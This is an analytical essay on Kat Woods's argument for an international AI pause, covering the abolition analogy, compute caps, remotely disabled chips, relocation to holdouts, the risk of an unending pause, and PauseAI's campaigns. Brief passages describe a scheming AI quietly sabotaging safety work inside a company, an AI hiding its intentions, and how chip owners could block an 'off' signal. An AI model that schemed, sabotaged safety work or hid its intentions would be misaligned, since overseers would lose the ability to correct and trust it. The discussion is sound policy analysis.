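Woods used Britain's abolition of slavery to answer the worry that a few countries would pause AI while the rest carried on. After Britain abolished slavery, she said, it tried to abolish it elsewhere, partly from moral concern and partly because it didn't want others to keep an advantage it had given up. She argued that if America and Britain paused AI, they would likewise press others to join, and each new country would add to the pressure.

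The history broadly supports her, although Britain began earlier than she implied. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, 26 years before it voted to end slavery in most of the empire, and the navy soon began seizing slave ships. British warships entered Brazilian ports in 1850, and Brazil banned the import of slaves that year. In 1873 Britain persuaded the Sultan of Zanzibar to close his slave market by threatening a blockade, which is the episode Woods mentioned.

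But self-interest also led Britain to keep buying what slaves produced while it fought the slave trade. Its mills ran on cotton that enslaved people grew in the American South, and in 1846 Parliament voted to cut the duties on foreign sugar, much of which came from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil. A country that had paused AI might similarly ban training at home and import cheap AI services from a country that hadn't.

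Britain also had the world's strongest navy, and still needed 66 years to get from its own ban to the treaty with Zanzibar. The comparison is most useful once the great powers have agreed and are pressing smaller countries to follow. Woods imagined China, America and Britain leaning on France or Canada, which seems plausible. Getting China and America to agree is harder, and neither can use naval force to coerce the other.

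### A cap on computing and a switch in the chips

Woods left the details of a pause to policymakers and technical experts, but she mentioned two possible tools. One was a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a new model, perhaps set at the amount used for ChatGPT. A government can enforce such a limit because frontier training is expensive and takes months, which gives inspectors time to notice it.

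A fixed cap on computing gets looser every year as researchers find better algorithms. If the cap is 100 units and training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after two years developers could do with 100 units what took 900 at the start, without breaking the rule.

Three is a round number. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months, which makes training 2.5 times as efficient after one year and 6.3 times after two. At that rate, a cap set when Woods gave her interview would have allowed about nine times as much effective training by December 2026. The estimate is old, very uncertain and based on image recognition. The rate for language models may now be higher, since Amodei says that AI's help with research has drastically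 sped up progress since the summer of 2026.

A government could keep lowering the cap. To hold effective training steady at that rate, it would have to cut the cap from 100 units to 40 after one year and 16 after two. Each cut would bring smaller and cheaper projects under the law, so enforcement would become harder as the pause went on. Progress in algorithms might slow if companies could no longer test new ideas at full scale, but nobody knows by how much.

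A cap on training also doesn't limit how many copies of a finished model people run. Woods's example of a minimum viable x-risk was a billion copies of an AI as clever as Einstein, so her fears would justify limits on running models as well as training them.

Her second tool was a chip that somebody could switch off remotely if its owner broke the rules. One way to build it is to have the chip check for a signed digital licence that expires, and stop working or slow down if the licence isn't renewed. That is safer than an "off" signal, which an owner could block by disconnecting the machine.

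She thought this was feasible because one company makes the chips. She probably meant Nvidia, which designs most of them but relies on other firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, AMD sells a rival line, and Huawei designs chips that a Chinese manufacturer produces. Manufacturing is still a bottleneck, because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips produced outside China, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest ones. But several companies and governments would have to agree to a switch.

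Buyers would also have to accept a kill switch. In the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers could exploit them. Millions of chips without a switch are already in use. China might accept one under a treaty that gave it some control over the system, but would hardly accept one that only Washington could use.

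### Relocation and the race with China

If some countries paused, developers could move to others. Woods expected "a bit of a whack-a-mole thing", in which campaigners would start with the places closest to dangerous AI and then work through the rest. Barnett is much more pessimistic. He compares AI to tax havens, which survive even though most governments would like to get rid of them, because a small country gains so much by refusing to cooperate. He thinks AI would be far more tempting, since a country that developed it alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

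Barnett's reasoning and Woods's story about Britain both start from the fact that as more countries pause, they have more reason to want the others to join, but each holdout gains more by staying out. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how powerful the holdout is. A small haven that depends on American chips would struggle to resist America and China together, but nobody could easily force either America or China to pause.

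American chip controls show that such pressure can work but can also be evaded. Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, so Chinese companies rented the same chips in data centres abroad. A new rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. BigGo Finance reported that Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The loophole stayed open for about four years, even though closing it was in America's own interest.

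The restrictions do seem to hurt Chinese developers, who have complained that they can't get enough advanced chips. That supports Woods's belief that governments can slow AI by controlling computing power. A joint pause could use the same licences and customer records.

The United States, however, is using chip controls to stay ahead. Woods imagined countries giving something up and then pressing others to do the same, but the United States is asking China to slow down while continuing its own work. Amodei wants both cooperation with China and continued chip controls. In January he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). As long as that remains true, a pause would be fairly easy to enforce, but China would have to agree to stop while behind. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which won't have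 an American off switch.

### Tyranny, or a pause that never ends

Barnett thinks a long pause would probably require a world government, and perhaps a police state, because training keeps getting cheaper. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years, so even if a ban on hardware made computing eleven times as expensive, the increase would be erased in about a decade. If algorithms also kept improving at the rate he cites, the cost of training would return to its earlier level in only about two years. Eventually, he argues, people could train dangerous AI on ordinary machines, and the authorities would have to watch everyone. They might have to police research papers too, because new algorithms are only ideas.

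Woods didn't address this directly, though her remark that hardly anything except death is permanent suggests that she would prefer a long tyranny to extinction. Barnett would too if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he doesn't think the evidence shows that one is. If a pause led to even fifty years of tyranny and turned out to be unnecessary, it would have done terrible harm.

The danger of a police state depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. For the first few years, inspectors would need to watch a limited number of chip factories and very large data centres, which is no more oppressive than inspecting nuclear plants. Barnett himself expects a police state only if a pause has to last more than a few decades. Advocates could therefore support a pause of five or ten years without accepting everything a century-long pause would require, provided they could get it to end.

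Barnett doubts that they could. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Germany closed its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to phase out nuclear power. That example is a little weaker than it looks, because Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had extended the life of its reactors only the year before the accident. But it shows how a temporary halt can give longtime opponents a chance to make it permanent.

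His other argument applies directly to Woods. He doubts that companies required to prove an AI safe could do so within decades if the main fear is that it will hide its intentions. Woods was sure that people would eventually learn to read an AI's mind. If she is wrong, the pause she described as temporary would never end.

Some moratoriums do end. In 1974 biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on rules for resuming most of them, with stricter containment for the riskier ones. They did not have to prove the work was perfectly safe. Woods wanted to settle the goal first and let experts work out the specifics, which makes sense for something like chip design. But the test for ending a pause determines whether she is asking for a delay or a ban, and a government would want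 to know which before it agreed to a pause.

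## Her support for PauseAI and the dispute over public campaigning, 2024 to 2026

Near the end of the 2024 Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg asked Woods what an ordinary person could do. She named PauseAI first among places to donate, saying it was doing great work but was short of money. She did not claim a role there. For people who would rather fund alignment research, she suggested giving through experts who pass donations on to projects they know how to judge, and named Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave. She also mentioned the Nonlinear Network, which she runs.

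She directed volunteers to PauseAI's Discord server and to its list of 75 projects, which needed writers, programmers, legal advisers and people to circulate petitions. She also urged listeners to phone their representatives, which she had heard could take three minutes. People who work in politics had told her that few constituents call, so the calls get noticed. The smallest step was to post about AI online or add a pause symbol to a profile name, as Woods has done on the EA Forum.

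### Do most people already agree?

Woods thinks such small acts matter because most people already agree with her. She compared the situation to the emperor with no clothes, where everyone sees the problem but goes along with it until somebody speaks up. In her view, campaigners therefore have to show politicians and companies how many people want caution. When Greenberg asked what the public thought, she said she had forgotten the exact figures but that "well above 50%" wanted to move forward cautiously. She also remembered that a majority supported a pause or a slowdown.

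Later polls mostly support her. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. That autumn a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and its figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent stop. Neither survey asked about the treaty that PauseAI proposes.

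Answering a poll also takes less effort than joining a protest. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cites polls from 2023 and 2024 in which 77% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. The same post complains that only a little over 1,000 people had promised to join a planned march on Washington against superintelligence.

PauseAI has encountered this gap in its own lobbying. In June 2026, da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, set out the group's case in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them but asked for more public support. An Australian volunteer commented that a politician's staff had claimed no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys showed about four-fifths of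 Australians worried about its harms. If politicians hear so little about AI from constituents, Woods's three-minute phone calls could be very useful.

But the callers may not want what Woods wants. She told Greenberg that people were worried about their jobs, "which is step one", and joked that the AI would kill them afterwards. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints they have about AI. A pause on future models would do little for somebody who fears losing a job to the models already on sale, and the "AI harvest" Woods favours would mean using today's models in more places. A politician could satisfy many of these voters with a law on layoffs or data centres, without restricting frontier AI.

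### Memes and their critics

Woods follows her own advice about posting online. In a forum comment, she wrote that her outreach was going well and that others could copy it, but that she would share her methods only in private, which makes her success hard to check. In another comment, she suggested that calling AI companies "labs" might help the cause because the word makes people think of mad scientists. David Moss, another user, replied that somebody could test this, and that he would have expected the word to make people think better of the companies.

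Woods's memes on Reddit annoyed a LessWrong user called just_browsing, who wrote a post titled "Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods". The post said her content felt like "engagement bait" that tried to convince readers without making them any smarter. The user shared her worry about AI and usually agreed with the facts behind the memes. But just_browsing thought one meme gave the impression that every objection to AI risk was easy to debunk and that only a stupid person would still have doubts, even though thoughtful people have worked on these questions for years and remain uncertain. The user feared that bad memes would make people take AI safety less seriously, as stunts by the animal rights group PETA may have done for veganism.

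Another user, seed, found the memes funny and answered that AI safety exists to stop dangerous AI, whether or not it makes anyone smarter. The user argued that LessWrong's rule of explaining instead of persuading doesn't apply to the rest of the internet, and that an appeal to feelings need not mislead anyone. The user also defended PETA, using an example from PETA's own website, in which the group won welfare improvements from McDonald's after two years of negotiation and more than 400 demonstrations. The example is good evidence that sustained pressure can work on a company able to grant a specific request, but little evidence about whether memes do.

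Neither of them had data on whether Woods's posts change minds. Her memes score well on Reddit, but just_browsing pointed out that the people who dislike them may have left. Her own theory is that most people already agree with her, which suggests judging a post by whether readers go on to call a politician. An anonymous upvote doesn't show a politician that a voter cares, and a meme that mocks doubters is aimed at the minority who disagree.

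Other campaigners now use social media in a similar way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on explaining how rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

### Pauses with conditions attached

Some safety researchers would rather not put companies under this kind of pressure. In the 2023 forum debate on a pause, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued that such pressure makes companies try to look good instead of doing good, so safety staff spend their time on whatever outsiders can see. The researcher recommended campaigning for conditional pauses, under which a company must stop if tests find a specified dangerous ability in its model, and may resume once it has adequate protections.

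Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, defended a voluntary version later that year. He said he would pause AI if it were up to him. Since it wasn't, he saw company safety commitments as a compromise that people with very different views could accept, because someone who expects no danger loses little by promising to stop if it appears.

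The compromise is weak because a company can rewrite its own promise. Anthropic, which published the first of these policies in 2023, dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause in February 2026. It has since accepted some short delays, but the compromise depended on companies keeping the promise when doing so was no longer in their interest. This strengthens the case for putting the conditions into law, and politicians are more likely to do that if voters ask for it.

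Another objection to a conditional pause is that waiting would make a pause harder to achieve, as Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. One reason to expect this, according to Da Rui and Fournes, is that governments are building AI into public services and defence. The more they depend on it, the harder it becomes for them to act against the companies that supply it.

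In July 2026 marchers in San Francisco asked the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to a pause if every other major lab credibly did the same, which is close to Woods's "I'll stop if you stop". The writer Robin Sloan joined them because this demand impressed him. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

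Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues nearly the opposite, that such hedged demands can rally only so many people and that anger at unaccountable billionaires reaches far more. Both views may be right, since hedged demands attract people like Sloan, but there may be too few of them to worry a politician.

### Why many sympathisers keep their distance

In March 2025 a computer science student asked other people in AI safety why so few of them told anyone to support PauseAI when so many wanted to slow AI down. Some blamed the group's website, where PauseAI suggested requiring approval for training runs above a certain size, for example a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One critic pointed out that he could train a model that big himself. PauseAI also proposed banning models expected to score above 86% on a test of general knowledge unless their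 makers could guarantee safety, although plenty of harmless models already scored higher. These are fair complaints about PauseAI's judgement, but the group could answer them by editing its website. They don't apply to Woods, who left the thresholds to experts.

Others thought the demand itself was a mistake. They said the AI safety movement had little political influence and should use it for modest measures such as reporting rules, which are harder to attack. One critic said the delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019 and the 2023 open letter now looked like false alarms, as the boy's warnings did to the villagers in Woods's parable. Several people objected that it would be bad if only the more careful companies stopped. Da Rui and Fournes now say that PauseAI asks for a binding international treaty and never for a unilateral pause.

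One participant doubted that there would be many warning shots, meaning accidents alarming enough to change policy, arguing that a scheming AI would be more likely to sabotage safety work quietly inside a company than to kill people in public. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts at least partly against this view, since it helped change Dario Amodei's mind, though he called for pacing rather than a pause.

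One supporter admitted to feeling silly about backing PauseAI because street protests lack the prestige of research and long policy reports.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht raises an objection that would apply even to a well-run campaign. He argues that people join a movement for a specific demand and judge its leaders by whether they stick to it. Useful AI policy keeps changing, so the leaders will eventually have to choose between a better policy and their members, who may see the change as a betrayal. Da Rui and Fournes say that a pause is only a means to PauseAI's goal and that they would back a better means if one appeared. But they also say that a movement needs one clear demand, and volunteers who joined for a pause may not support a different one.

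PauseAI US thinks a bold demand helps people who ask for less. In *Donate to help Pause AI*, the group says it expects most of its good effects to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider reasonable, even if no treaty follows. The critics fear that a bold demand will instead make modest proposals look extreme by association.

Research on protest gives the campaigners some support. A participant in the 2025 debate cited many observational studies and about four natural experiments in which nonviolent protests were followed by changes in votes or policy. One donor had given to both PauseAI groups on a guess that protests work, and has since become more confident that peaceful ones probably help (*Where I Am Donating in 2025*, 2025). But the studies concern other causes, most of which didn't require agreement between two rival superpowers.

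### What PauseAI has done

According to da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and has groups in more than fifteen countries. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer. Its first coordinated campaign, around a summit in India in February 2026, involved twelve national groups and produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The group has since introduced a tool that lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians count such messages and don't judge how well they are written. That is probably true, but messages that are easier to send show less about how the senders will vote.

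PauseAI's most visible event was a march in London on 28 February 2026, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, said, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last" (PauseAI, 2026). The group's news list puts turnout at around 500, while da Rui and Fournes say 300. Either would be a small crowd for London, though only a handful of people came to the first protest in 2023.

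PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug and several other groups, some of them concerned with harms that AI already causes. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, philh (2026) reported mixed feelings about the march. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. Another marcher denied this, saying that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand and that nobody seemed to change their mind. The same marcher was disappointed that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction.

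There is better evidence of influence on a smaller scale. Sixty policymakers signed an open letter from PauseAI's British group to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The article that broke the story established that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

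Eight members of the European Parliament attended a PauseAI conference in Brussels. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest restricting development beyond certain capability thresholds. His suggestion, one of PauseAI's most promising results, is a conditional pause, close to what the anonymous researcher recommended in 2023.

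No government has adopted the treaty PauseAI wants. The group is strongest in Europe and Australia and has no organised presence in Asia, while the leading developers are in the United States and China. One commenter guessed, without claiming evidence, that a treaty would be three times as likely if American policymakers pushed for it as if Australian ones did. Another pointed out that the US administration had recently banned Anthropic's Fable model without a visible public movement behind the ban. Fournes replied that another president can undo a decision made overnight, and that a change with public support would last longer.

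PauseAI US runs the American campaign, lobbying Congress and organising volunteers across the country. Da Rui and Fournes stress that its leaders and approach differ from those of the international group, but several readers doubted that the public would notice. One, whom Holly Elmore has criticised harshly online, called the disclaimer insufficient and said he wouldn't give to either group while they shared a name and she led the American one. A member of her staff defended her for telling people that it is morally wrong to advance AI capabilities, and another reader saw that bluntness as a reason to consider donating. Woods directs listeners to the international group's Discord server, but someone who searched for PauseAI instead could easily end up funding PauseAI US.

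PauseAI also attracts fewer famous supporters than its cause does. More than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a call to ban superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. A sympathetic commenter wondered whether people wanted a pause but didn't want to be seen with PauseAI. Fournes blamed PauseAI's lack of reach, noting that the Future of Life Institute, which promoted the statement, spent $17 million in 2024. He added that Bengio and others keep their distance on purpose to protect their standing as moderates, which partly supports the commenter's suggestion.

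Because anyone can join PauseAI's public Discord server, the group will sometimes have to answer for strangers. On 10 April 2026, somebody attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary weapon, and some people online called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and said that the suspect had joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The same server has also brought in people such as a software developer who quit his job to volunteer full time.

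PauseAI was still short of money two years after Woods asked people to fund it. In June 2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. They said its funds would last until October.
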